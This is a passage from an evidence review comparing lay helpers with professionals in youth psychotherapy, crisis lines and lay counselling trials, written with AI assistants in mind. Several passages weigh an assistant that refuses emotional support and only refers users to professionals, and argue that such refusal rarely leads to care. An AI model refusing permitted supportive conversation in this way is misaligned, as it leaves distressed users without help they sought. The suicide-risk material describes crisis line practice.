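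The last row covers anxious, depressed or withdrawn adolescents. When professionals treated them, the average patient ended up better off than 91% of the control group. When lay helpers treated them, the figure was 50%, which is what one would expect if the treatment neither helped nor harmed them.

Weisz and colleagues thought that the techniques for managing disruptive behaviour might be clear-cut enough to teach to parents and teachers in a short course, while treating subtler inward problems might require substantial professional training. This is plausible. A teacher can probably learn quickly to ignore shouting and reward a boy for staying in his seat. It is harder to work out why a quiet fifteen-year-old has stopped seeing her friends, and her teacher may not have noticed.

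### Reasons for caution

The figures in the last row come from very few studies. The test of training against problem type included only 59 studies, and lay helpers gave the treatment in nine of them. Twenty-two of the 59 concerned adolescents. Those 22 were split across three levels of training and two types of problem, an average of fewer than four studies per combination, so one unusual study could have changed a figure substantially.

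The 1.33 and the 0.01 were also the highest and lowest of 12 averages, one for each combination of training, problem type and age group. The extremes of a set of noisy estimates tend to be exaggerated, so both would probably move towards the middle in a new set of studies. There is some sign that the 1.33 is exaggerated. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, a later review of 40 randomised trials, reports that 39% of young people in therapy responded, against 24% in control conditions. If outcomes follow the normal distribution, that gap corresponds to an effect size of about 0.4, and the review's figures for recovery (58% against 36%) correspond to a little under 0.6. Professionals may well do better than the average therapist in those trials, but 1.33 is more than twice either effect size.

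The lay helpers were typically parents or teachers, who control a child's bedtime, homework and rewards. That authority may be a large part of why they did so well with disruptive behaviour, but it could be a handicap with a withdrawn adolescent, who may not want to confide in them. If so, the low figure is partly due to who the helpers were rather than their lack of a degree. A volunteer the adolescent has never met might do better or worse.

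The comparison was between different studies, so differences in measurement could also have produced some of the gap. In the 1995 review, it was mainly peers and the treated children who reported improvement in overcontrolled problems, while teachers and trained observers saw little or none. If the lay-helper studies relied more on teachers and observers, lay helpers would look ineffective even if the children felt better. Differences in case difficulty are a less likely explanation, since Weisz and colleagues suspected that professionals took the harder cases.

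The result also depended on the statistical method. The main analysis in 1995 weighted each effect size by its precision, so large studies counted more. In a second analysis that counted all studies equally, the effect of training did not depend significantly on the type of problem.

For example, suppose three studies test lay help for anxiety. Two have 20 participants each and find effects of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third has 200 participants and finds −0.05. Counting the studies equally gives an average of 0.48, a medium effect. Weighting them by sample size gives 0.08, which is close to zero.

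Weighting is usually better, but when a group contains only a few studies, the weighted average can be little more than the result of one large study. The weighted method that Weisz and colleagues used also assumes that all the studies in a group have the same true effect. If the true effects vary, the method makes differences between groups seem more certain than they are. This may partly explain why the weighted analysis produced more significant differences than the unweighted one.

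Weighting can't be the whole explanation, though, since the 1987 review found the same order of professionals, students and lay helpers without it. This agreement between two separate sets of studies is the best reason to take the exception seriously, but they differ on its size. For overcontrolled problems, lay helpers' average effect was 0.53 in the first review, a worthwhile benefit, and 0.14 in the second.

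The age difference was more consistent across the two analyses of the 1995 data. In both, lay helpers did significantly better than professionals when working with children under 12, but had no significant advantage with adolescents. The good overall result for lay helpers therefore comes largely from younger children, and is weak evidence about teenagers, who are more likely to write to a chatbot.

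### Trauma therapy and other later reviews

*Associations between therapist factors and treatment efficacy in randomized controlled trials* (Grainger, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) examined 40 trials of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for children and young people and found no general difference in efficacy by the therapist's profession or education. The therapy treats post-traumatic stress disorder, in which people relive a terrible event and avoid reminders of it. This is an inward problem, so a difference would be expected if training mattered most for such problems.

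Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had the largest average effect, 1.11 (positive numbers mean fewer symptoms than in the control group). But nearly all their trials compared therapy with a waiting list or another passive control, and almost any treatment looks better against a waiting list than against an alternative treatment. Among trials with passive controls, the other therapists averaged 0.70, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

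Across all trials, the average effect size was 0.47 for lay therapists and 0.80 for professionals. This difference wasn't significant either, but the confidence intervals were wide, so a real gap of a third of a standard deviation could easily have gone undetected. In trials where the control group received an alternative treatment, lay therapists did slightly better than professionals, averaging 0.47 against 0.35.

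The exception was trials with passive controls, in which professionals averaged 1.10 and lay therapists 0.38. Grainger and colleagues caution that only one study with lay therapists used such a control. Their results table lists five lay comparisons, but four come from a single paper on group therapy in Kenya and Tanzania. The control groups in that paper received usual care, whereas most of the professionals' trials used a waiting list. This is too little evidence for a general conclusion about lay therapists.

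The classification of therapists was also rough. Counsellors with only a school education count as professionals in one Zambian trial, while counsellors with master's degrees count as lay therapists in an American one. Errors like these would tend to make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

Most of the trials also gave therapists specific training and supervised them, often at least every two weeks. Grainger and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which 66% of trauma therapists who worked with children said they never received clinical supervision. A lay therapist in one of these trials may therefore have had more expert support than many professionals get in ordinary practice. The trials reported too little detail to test how much of the benefit came from supervision.

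Other recent reviews cover poorer countries, where professionals are scarce and lay helpers treat many young people. *Youth Psychotherapy Interventions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries and Throughout the World* (Ng, 2023) is an editorial on a meta-analysis of 34 trials. It reports medium effects for treatment by lay providers, comparable to those of youth psychotherapy in general. Ng adds, citing a different review, that people did better with trained mental health providers.

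A medium effect in these countries is less impressive than it sounds. *Psychotherapies seem to be especially effective in low- and middle-income countries*, by Venturo-Conerly, the meta-analysis's lead author, describes the meta-analysis's overall effect as more than twice that in a similar review of mostly rich countries. Nobody knows why, though weaknesses in some trials may have contributed. Comparing lay helpers in Kenya with professionals in the United States would therefore overstate the lay helpers' relative effectiveness.

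*Mental health interventions for adolescents with depression and anxiety* (Yin, Tian and Auslander, 2026) comes closest to testing on new data the earlier finding that training sometimes mattered for young people. It reviewed 22 trials in poorer countries with adolescents who had symptoms but no diagnosis. For depression, the median effect was 1.01 when specialists gave the treatment and 0.26 when lay providers did. For anxiety, the medians were 1.35 and 0.58.

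These gaps resemble the pattern from 1995, but the trials differed just as much in quality. Only one of the five specialist trials for depression was adequately powered, and their effects ranged from 0.04 to 2.88. Four of the six lay trials were adequately powered, with effects from 0.07 to 0.39. Small trials are more likely to be published when they find large effects, which may explain part of the specialists' lead. Yin and colleagues rated the certainty of the depression result as high for lay helpers and very low for specialists. We can therefore be fairly confident that the lay-delivered programmes helped a little, but not that specialists would have helped four times as much.

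Even the lay result is only partly about conversation with a person, because one of the six programmes was web-based and another trained working memory. For anxiety, Yin and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Alozkan-Sever and colleagues, which found that specialists did better than non-specialists with young people who had clinical levels of symptoms. The review by Yin and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute this.

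### Anxious and depressed teenagers

Together, these reviews give some reason to think that training matters more for a persistently anxious or depressed teenager than for the typical adult client in the older studies, but they do not show how much more. A teenager who has been low for weeks should see a professional if at all possible, and a lay helper's job should include getting them to one.

Lay support may still be worth something to them in the meantime. All six lay trials of depression in the review by Yin and colleagues had effects above zero, which counts against taking the 0.01 literally. The studies also tested courses of treatment for a problem, not whether it helps a teenager to talk to someone kind on a bad evening, and a conversation can be valuable without treating a disorder.

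These figures greatly change the earlier calculation of how many people must see a professional before refusing support does more good than giving it. The threshold is 52 of every 100 teenagers with the 1987 averages for overcontrolled problems, 17 with the 1995 averages, and one with the 1995 figures for adolescents.

That last result favors refusing only because it assumes that a supportive helper refers nobody. If support does no harm and leads at least as many teenagers to professional care as refusing does, refusing has no advantage, even if the support is ineffective as treatment. The figures for adolescents therefore make referral more important, but they don't show that refusing is a good way to achieve it.

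Referral can be difficult for teenagers, who often need an adult to arrange or pay for an appointment. *A cluster-randomized trial of interventions for adolescent mental disorders in Zimbabwe*, which compared young and adult lay counsellors, suggests that young people may lack the autonomy to carry out solutions they reach in counselling. Most of the young Americans who had sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody, so for many of them the first step towards seeing a professional may be deciding which adult to tell.

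## Crisis lines from the 1970s to 2026

Most studies of lay helpers tested treatment that lasted weeks or months. A person who writes to an AI assistant late at night often wants a single, immediate, anonymous conversation with a stranger. Crisis lines have offered this by telephone since the 1950s, and volunteers have answered many of the calls.

Samaritans, a British charity founded in 1953, still relies on volunteers. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* describes their role as listening respectfully, without judging or directing the caller. Samaritans aims to offer one-off support, though many people call repeatedly. Community volunteers also staffed the early American hotlines. According to Pratt (2012), hotline work became more professional in the 2000s, and more hotlines began to pay their workers. In 2023 one American charity closed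 its helpline and pointed people to a chatbot instead.

Like an AI assistant, a crisis line worker cannot see the person, knows nothing about them beforehand and may never hear from them again. The caller can hang up at any moment. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) suggests that some people choose the telephone because they want to keep this control or are reluctant to commit to treatment. But crisis line workers have supervisors and can send an ambulance, and their callers know they have contacted a crisis service. Many people who talk to a general-purpose assistant about a bad evening would not have called a crisis line.

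### The steps of a call

The largest American service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres. It was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until 2022, when it took the short number 988. The Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets out the common rules its centres follow, and a supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, explains how to apply them.

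The worker begins a call by trying to build enough trust that the caller will talk openly and help plan for their own safety. The worker must ask about suicide, whatever reason the caller gives for calling. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation. Workers may use their own words, but they must find out whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Someone who has already acted may need medical help before the conversation continues.

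Joiner and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which screening questions about suicide did not make young people more distressed or more suicidal. This was also true of the high-risk group, who were depressed or had attempted suicide before. The trial is evidence against the common worry that asking about suicide could put the idea in someone's head.

If the caller has had suicidal thoughts, the worker assesses four things, which the Lifeline adopted as its standards in 2007:

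- Desire includes the wish to die and the feelings that feed it, such as hopelessness, loneliness, feeling trapped and believing oneself a burden.
- Intent means a plan, preparations, a stated intention to die or an attempt already under way.
- Capability covers access to means, past attempts, intoxication, agitation and lack of sleep, among other things.
- Buffers are whatever ties the person to life, such as company, plans, beliefs, reasons for living and a good connection with the worker.

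The combination matters more than any single item. Suppose a caller whose marriage has ended says that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up. She has no plan, has never attempted suicide, and her sister is staying with her. Under the 2007 standards, her desire alone is a sign of distress that calls for a prompt referral, but not of imminent danger. If she also had either intent or capability, her risk would depend heavily on her buffers. If she had desire, intent and capability, the standards would treat her risk as high even with her sister there.

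Experts built this scheme from research on its separate parts, and Joiner and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested the scheme as a whole. Nine years later, in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) wrote that they knew of no study testing how well the four elements identify people in imminent danger. The scheme is a sensible list of things for workers to ask about, but it has not been shown to predict what a caller will do.

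The worker and caller then make a safety plan. Ideally they write down the caller's warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals to contact, and steps to make the caller's surroundings safer. The worker may also offer a follow-up call.

Active rescue means sending emergency services to a caller at imminent risk, if necessary without consent. The Lifeline's current policy no longer uses the term, but it still requires the practice as a last resort. A worker who believes a caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon must first try to agree with them on something less invasive. If the caller can't or won't take part, or an attempt is already under way, the worker must send help with or without consent. A supervisor has to be available at all hours, and staff review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.

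### What monitors heard

Early research on crisis lines revealed little about the conversations themselves. Mishara and Daigle recount that investigators in the 1970s checked whether centres recorded callers' details properly or timed how long it took to reach a volunteer. For Mishara and Daigle's own 1990s study, *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, researchers listened to 617 calls from suicidal people to 110 volunteers at two centres and sorted what the volunteers said into 20 categories. Depressed mood eased in 14% of calls, and suicidal thoughts became less urgent in 27%. Mood improved more when volunteers used a larger share of nondirective responses, such as reflecting back what the caller felt.

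*Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues, 2007) reports the largest monitoring study. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened silently to 2,611 calls at 14 centres in the 1-800-SUICIDE network. The main results concern 1,431 crisis calls. In 723 of these, slightly more than half, the worker never asked about suicide. In 159 calls, the worker knew the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method, but workers asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was in progress.

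A suicide attempt was in progress during 33 monitored calls. The monitors knew of emergency services going to six of these callers, and another eight callers changed their minds. In the other 19 calls, the monitors observed nothing that reduced the danger.

Some workers also handled calls badly, which average outcomes would not have shown. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that 15.6% of the calls fell below the study's minimum standard, for example because the worker lacked empathy or respect. In four calls the worker told the caller to go ahead with suicide. The research team started an emergency rescue in two cases where the worker had failed to.

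Clinicians might not have done better. In earlier research cited by Joiner and colleagues, mental health professionals and family doctors also failed to ask about suicide or to follow up on what patients told them.

In the same study, callers improved more when workers were supportive, made good contact and worked through the problem with them. Empathy and respect were associated with better ratings and fewer callers hanging up. These correlations may partly reflect the callers' effect on workers, since it is easier to be warm to a calm caller than to an angry one.

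Workers at Lifeline centres may ask callers about suicide more often now. Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines in 2014. Workers asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centres in the Lifeline network and 52% at other centres. The network's standards may explain the gap, though better-run centres may also be more likely to join. Even within the network, workers asked about past attempts in only 27% of calls.

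### Changes during and after the call

Two companion studies at eight American centres in 2003 and 2004 followed up with callers after their calls. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), Kalafat and colleagues assessed 1,617 crisis callers whom the centres had not classed as suicidal. Callers' distress and hopelessness fell during the call and had fallen further when researchers spoke to 801 of them again, on average 13 days later. Of the 801, 52 (about one in 15) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they first called, and 27 of those said they had told the worker. The centres had not done a risk assessment for any of the 52. These findings are a good reason to ask about suicidal thoughts even when callers don't raise the subject.

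The other study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould et al., 2007), assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and reached 380 of them again within about three weeks. Intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call, but only hopelessness and pain kept falling afterwards. By the follow-up, 43.2% of those reached had had suicidal thoughts again and nearly 3% had made an attempt. How strongly a caller intended to die at the end of the call was the only independent predictor of later suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts, so a worker has good reason to ask about it again before hanging up.

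Less research exists on young callers. Hoffberg and colleagues describe King and colleagues' study of 100 taped calls to Kids Helpline in Australia. Raters judged that callers' suicidal thoughts and mental state improved significantly by the end of the call, but 14% of callers were still suicidal.

Researchers have also measured how often crisis line referrals lead to professional care. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2012), Gould and colleagues interviewed 654 callers about two weeks after a worker had referred them to some kind of care. About half of those with a mental health referral had used a service. In Hoffberg and colleagues' breakdown of these results, 76.7% of callers who were already in treatment had used mental health care, compared with 26.1% of those who were not.

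In the earlier invented example, refusing support did more good than giving it only if more than 60 of every 100 people then saw a professional. Among callers who were not already in treatment, about 26 of every 100 saw one after a trained person referred them at the end of a supportive call. A two-sentence refusal from an assistant would have to be more than twice as effective as that referral. The comparison is rough, because the callers may have differed from assistant users in insurance and severity and some may have found care more than two weeks after the call, but it makes 60 look very optimistic.

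Referral can work much better when someone is ready to receive the person. Britton and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, linked Veterans Crisis Line records to the medical files of 13,444 veterans the line had referred. Of those who had not recently used the veterans' health service, 71% came in for care within seven days. The line is part of the same health system and passes callers to that system's suicide prevention coordinators. Veterans are also entitled to care that many other callers would have to pay for, so the coordinators may account for only part of this result.

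### Training, volunteers and experience

*Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) is the best-designed study in this field. It tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a workshop that teaches people to explore why someone wants to die and what might keep them alive. Seventeen Lifeline centres introduced the workshop in stages and in random order, so that centres still waiting could serve as a comparison. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people and rated how callers seemed by the end.

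The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal after the conversation were 1.74 times as high when the worker had ASIST training (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). If 40% of callers seemed less suicidal after talking to workers without the training, about 54% would after talking to workers who had it. Improvements in depression and hope were smaller.

SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) notes that ASIST-trained workers kept callers on the line longer than other workers did and talked more about reasons for living and about friends or family who could help. They did not show more empathy or assess risk more thoroughly. This suggests that a short course can improve what lay helpers do in a single conversation. Workers in both groups answered calls and had their centre's usual training, so the comparison is not evidence that a call is better than no call.

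The evidence conflicts on whether volunteers do as well as paid staff. In *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help* (2016), Mishara, Daigle and colleagues re-examined the 1,431 monitored American calls. Workers at centres staffed only by lay volunteers assessed risk more often, and showed more empathy and respect, than workers at centres staffed only by paid professionals. Mishara and colleagues consider this typical of research since the 1960s, and object that helplines increasingly require degrees.

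This striking result comes from an unplanned comparison of only 14 centres, so one or two badly managed centres could have produced much of the difference. A second study, of 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec, found no significant difference between volunteers and paid staff.

Experience seemed to matter in Quebec. Suicidal urgency rose during 12.2% of calls with workers who had less than 140 hours on the phones, compared with 5.4% of calls with more experienced workers. Part of the gap may be because less effective workers left before reaching 140 hours. Across all workers, urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and did not change in 76%.

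Volunteers appear to do worse than paid staff in the most dangerous calls. Gould and colleagues (2016) collected reports from 132 workers at eight Lifeline centres on 491 calls in which the worker believed the caller was at imminent risk. Volunteers got the caller to agree to some step towards safety in 59% of their calls, compared with 81% for paid staff. They intervened without the caller's consent in 43% of their calls, compared with 24% for paid staff.

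The volunteers averaged 6.6 hours a week on the phones and the paid staff 28.5, so Gould and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of being paid from the effect of working more hours. A volunteer who rarely meets an emergency may call for help sooner, perhaps unnecessarily. Full-time staff may also grow too comfortable with danger.

Many of the paid workers were probably lay helpers too, since only 20 of the 132 workers held a clinical licence. Licensed workers intervened without consent in 20% of their calls, and unlicensed workers in 30%. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a large advantage for licensed workers to a slight disadvantage. Workers' level of education made no detectable difference. These results suggest that practice matters at least as much as a degree, but they are too imprecise to show that a licence adds nothing.

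### The newest evaluations and their limits

Crisis lines now also work by chat and text, the format closest to an AI assistant. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises the team's earlier surveys. Nearly 90% of survey respondents who had contacted Crisis Text Line, an American texting service, said the conversation had helped, and nearly half of the suicidal texters felt less suicidal. Younger texters were more likely than older ones to find it helpful. People with marked depression, anxiety or isolation had worse results and were more likely to leave feeling worse. On the Lifeline's chat service, two-thirds of suicidal users found the conversation helpful. These figures are probably too favourable, because people who give up on a conversation may be less likely to fill in a survey about it.

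The main results of the 2025 paper come from telephone interviews with 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 Lifeline centres in 2020 and 2021. The interviews took place an average of about 13 days after the call. Of those interviewed, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. However, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

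It is easy to read too much into the 88.1%. About a quarter of the callers, 111 people, said they had been not at all likely to act on their thoughts. Only 51 callers in the whole sample said that the call hadn't stopped them or that the question did not apply. So more than 50 people credited the call with preventing something they said they had been not at all likely to do. Their answers may express gratitude as much as a judgement about what would have happened without the call.

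The sample also favours good results, because it probably leaves out the people whose calls went worst. Workers asked callers at the end of the call whether they could be contacted later, and did not ask anyone who needed emergency services.

Callers who felt that the worker had listened and connected with them were less likely to have suicidal thoughts later. About half of the callers had received a mental health referral, and they did no better than the rest on any of the three outcomes. Workers may have referred the people who were worse off, so the referrals could still have helped, but the result suggests that a referral is a poor substitute for the rest of the conversation.

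Like most of the older adult studies, these before-and-after studies had no untreated group. Researchers can hardly create one by randomly leaving some suicidal callers' calls unanswered. People tend to call at their worst moment, and many would feel better two weeks later anyway. Such recovery explains a fall in distress over weeks more easily than one over half an hour. Ratings of change within a call may be biased in other ways, because callers may want to please the worker and a monitor may hear improvement that isn't there.

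Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published up to May 2018 and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. One was the ASIST study, and the other compared programmes for the families and friends of suicidal men but had serious faults in its execution. The review concludes that high-quality evidence of effectiveness is lacking, but still supports continuing and expanding crisis lines. A newer review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found nine studies of telephone lines, all reporting less suicidal distress afterwards, though their agreement adds little if they share a weakness.

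Follow-up is often poor, and long follow-up is rare. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a study of a Chinese hotline, is an exception.

| Study | Original group | Reached later | Time after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalafat and colleagues, 2007 | 1,617 nonsuicidal crisis callers | 49.5% | About 2 weeks |
| Gould and colleagues, 2007 | 1,085 suicidal callers | 35.0% | Up to about 3 weeks |
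| Mishara and colleagues, Quebec | 1,206 calls | 8.7% | 1 week |
| Chinese hotline study | 2,000 high-risk callers aged 12 to 25 | 82.8% | Up to 12 months |

The rate of suicide attempts after a call could be much higher than these studies found, because researchers could not reach many callers. In the 2007 study of suicidal callers, nearly 3% of those reached had attempted suicide since. If the rate was three times as high among the 65% not reached, the rate for all callers would be about 7%. In the Chinese study, 16.8% of those reached had carried out a suicidal act within the year, and those not reached had more often reported high intent.

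Long-term figures can be misleading without a fair comparison. In the only study that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, Chan and colleagues matched older users of a Hong Kong helpline to coroners' records over four years. Men who used the service died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. The most likely explanation is that helplines attract people who are already at high risk. The same problem will affect any study that compares chatbot users with everyone else.

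### The dispute over rescue without consent

The monitoring studies published in 2007 helped persuade the Lifeline that its centres did too little in emergencies. It responded with the *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2011), under which workers were to seek the caller's cooperation first and use active rescue if that failed. Draper and Murphy's *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* describes it as the first national policy of its kind, fully in place by 2012. According to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, two Samaritans centres in the network at first resisted the policy but eventually complied.

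Crisis centres seem to have become more likely to send emergency help. In the earlier study by Gould and colleagues, centres started a rescue for 37.9% of callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling. In the 2012 data on imminent-risk calls, emergency services went to 76.8% of callers with an attempt in progress. The two studies covered different groups of callers and recorded events differently, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

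Supporters of rescue argue that death is irreversible and that suicidal states often pass. People who contact a crisis line are usually ambivalent about dying, and Joiner and colleagues cite survivors who immediately regretted their attempt. The 988 Lifeline says its primary mission is to prevent suicide. It says it expects workers to call emergency services only when either risk is imminent or harm is under way, and the worker and the person in crisis cannot agree on a less invasive plan.

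Trans Lifeline, a hotline for trans people, argues the opposite in *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* It refuses to send police or emergency services without consent because it considers the visits risky for anyone and much more so for trans callers. It also says that hotlines often teach workers to treat any mention of suicidal thoughts as needing immediate intervention. This may be true of some lines, but the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's policy treats suicidal desire alone as insufficient grounds for intervening. In 2012, its workers sent emergency services without consent in only about a quarter of the 491 calls in which they thought the caller was at imminent risk of suicide.

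The Lifeline accepts part of the criticism. In its 2011 policy, it warned that involuntary rescue can be traumatic and stigmatising, and can deter people from seeking help again. In 2020 one of its committees discussed revising the policy with representatives who had personal experience of suicidal crises, according to *STPC Conference Call Summary August 2020* (2020). The recommendations listed in *STPC Conference Call Summary Dec 2020* (2020) included reducing unnecessary police involvement and teaching staff about the physical dangers of sending officers. The Lifeline introduced a new policy in December 2022. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that it had dropped the words "active rescue" but was not very different in practice.

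Much of the disagreement concerns callers who have not yet acted. In the 2012 data, workers intervened without consent in about half of the calls with an attempt in progress and in a fifth of those without one. Because the second group was much larger, it accounted for 76 of the 136 interventions. In those 76 calls, the worker was using an unvalidated scheme to predict what the caller would do. The wide gap between volunteers and full-time staff suggests that some visits were avoidable, or that some necessary ones never happened.

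If five of every 100 callers who receive a visit they refused would otherwise have died, 100 such visits could save at most five lives. One would have to weigh those lives against any injuries and trauma the visits caused, and the deaths of people who stopped calling because they feared a visit. None of the evaluations provides these numbers. The 2012 study could not follow up with callers, and the 2025 interviews excluded everyone who had needed emergency services. An assistant that cannot send anyone avoids this choice, but it is still unclear what users want it to do after they disclose suicidal thoughts.

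Both sides would prefer to send fewer police officers. The current policy requires centres to look for alternatives, such as mobile crisis teams of mental health workers who visit people, and to make formal agreements with any such team in their area. In 2012, crisis line workers sent a mobile crisis team, or arranged for one with the caller's agreement, in about 5% of imminent-risk calls, while police, sheriffs or ambulance crews went out in 43%.

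## Randomised trials of lay counsellors, 2005 to 2026

The crisis line evaluations had no untreated groups, but researchers can randomly assign people with milder anxiety or depression to a lay counsellor, a professional or a waiting list. In 2005 *Paraprofessionals for anxiety and depressive disorders*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, found only five randomised comparisons between lay helpers and professionals, with 106 clients in all.

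The average difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.40. The two kinds of helper could have been equally good, or one could have been much better, and the reviewers concluded that they had too few studies to tell. Their comparisons with untreated or placebo groups were more informative. In three of these, volunteers helped women, and the odds of a poor outcome were 0.30 times as high with a volunteer as without (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). If 60 of every 100 women stayed unwell without a volunteer, about 31 of every 100 would stay unwell with one.

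By 2005, there was evidence from randomised trials that volunteers could help some people, but hardly any on how they compared with professionals. Most later trials did not make that comparison either, often because they took place where there were few professionals.

### The Friendship Bench

Task-sharing means giving trained and supervised lay helpers work normally done by professionals. One of the best-known programmes is the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe, which had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people when researchers tested the programme. According to Abas, Bowers and colleagues (2016) in *‘Opening up the mind’*, a local psychiatrist started it in Harare in 2006 after community representatives asked for a mental health service that would cost nothing. The counsellors, women known in Harare as "grandmother health providers", counsel people on a wooden bench in the grounds of a clinic.

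Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention*, tested the Friendship Bench at 24 Harare clinics, half of which offered it. The counsellors were on average 53 years old, had ten years of schooling and lived near their clinic. They trained for nine days in common mental disorders, counselling skills, problem-solving therapy and self-care. They already worked for the city as health workers. According to the trial's protocol, *The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015), they had earlier learned to care for people with HIV at home and to follow up tuberculosis patients.

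Each client could have six sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, with up to an hour for the first, and the counsellor followed a detailed script. Suppose a client has lost her income, quarrels with her husband and has a sick child. The counsellor listens to the whole story, lists the problems with her and asks whether any are missing. The client chooses one problem to work on, say the lost income, and suggests possible solutions. The manual's instruction to counsellors is "don't tell client what to do". Together they turn one solution into a specific plan, such as asking two neighbours by Friday about sharing a market stall. At the next session they discuss how it went and work on any obstacle in the same way.

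Between sessions, clients received up to six encouraging calls or text messages. Counsellors phoned those who missed an appointment and visited them at home if they didn't answer. After four sessions, clients could also join a weekly group of women who had used the bench before. They talked about their lives while crocheting bags from recycled plastic, which they could sell.

The counsellors had a good deal of professional support. Under the protocol, a psychologist or another experienced clinician led weekly group supervision. Clinicians could listen to session recordings and used a checklist to see whether the counsellor had covered everything. A counsellor who got stuck during a session could get help from a supervisor at the clinic or by phone. The supervisors were health promotion officers with master's degrees and two months' extra training, and they were supported by psychologists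 and psychiatrists.

The programme also had rules for bringing in more expert help. Counsellors repeated the symptom questionnaire after the third session, and a psychiatrist assessed anyone whose score had worsened by even one point or who had suicidal thoughts. After the sixth session, counsellors referred clients who had not improved to a supervisor with mental health training. Under the protocol, a clinical psychologist would see a client at once if their score on a standard questionnaire reached 20 out of 27, the threshold for severe depression. Clients who needed a psychologist or psychiatrist could keep seeing the counsellor, so referral, unlike a blanket refusal, did not end the conversation.

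### A large effect in Harare and a smaller one elsewhere

The trial enrolled 573 adults, most of them women, and 42% had HIV. All had scored at least 9 out of 14 on a local questionnaire about symptoms of common mental disorders, and their average score was about 10.5. Six months later, the average was 3.81 at clinics with the bench and 8.90 at the other clinics. The adjusted difference was 4.86 points (95% confidence interval 4.10 to 5.63). At clinics with the bench, 13.7% of participants had symptoms of depression, compared with 49.9% at the others.

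These differences are very large, even though the comparison clinics also offered a nurse's evaluation, brief supportive counselling, education about mental disorders, and medication or referral where needed. But people who used the bench got far more time and attention, and could join a group that taught them a way to earn money. The trial therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much of the benefit came from problem-solving.

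*Effect of the Friendship Bench Intervention on Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* (2023) reports a much smaller benefit in a later trial of 516 people with HIV in a rural district of Zimbabwe. At six months, symptom scores on the same questionnaire had fallen by 1.57 points more with the Friendship Bench than with enhanced standard care, about a third of the difference in the Harare trial. By 12 months this advantage had disappeared, and a separate depression questionnaire showed no benefit at any point.

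Poor attendance is unlikely to explain the difference. According to *A guide to selecting psychological interventions*, 88% of the rural participants attended all six sessions, while the median in Harare was five. The rural participants were older and were all taking HIV medication, so they may have needed a different kind of help, or the first trial may have been unusually successful. Citing only the Harare result overstates the programme's likely benefit.

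Everyday use of the bench also differs from its use in a trial. Abas and colleagues examined records from three Harare clinics between 2010 and 2014, when 2,524 people used the bench. Nearly half came only once, and most of those who returned came twice. In 2013, counsellors asked their supervisor for advice or a further assessment after more than a third of recorded visits. They still needed weekly supervision after years of experience, and one said she wanted training in how to respond to someone who intended to kill themselves. No trial has tested the bench as people typically used it, for one or two conversations with a lay helper who often turned to someone more experienced.

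### Pooled estimates

Reviewers have combined many trials like these. *Effectiveness of non-medical health worker-led counselling on psychological distress* (Markkula, Lehti and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 review led by the psychologist Daisy Singla, which found an average effect of 0.49 across 27 trials. *Mental health interventions by lay counsellors* (Connolly, Vanchu-Orosco and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 trials from poorer countries with 5,612 participants. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* (Othman, Blekkenhorst and colleagues, 2026) pooled six trials of behavioural activation, which helps people who have withdrawn from life to plan and do things that they enjoy or that matter to them.

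In the table, positive effects favour lay help. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.

| Review | Trials | Average effect size (95% confidence interval) | Share of the control group that the average helped person outdid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla's 2017 review | 27 | 0.49 | 69% |
| Connolly and colleagues | 20 | 0.62 (0.37 to 0.87) | 73% |
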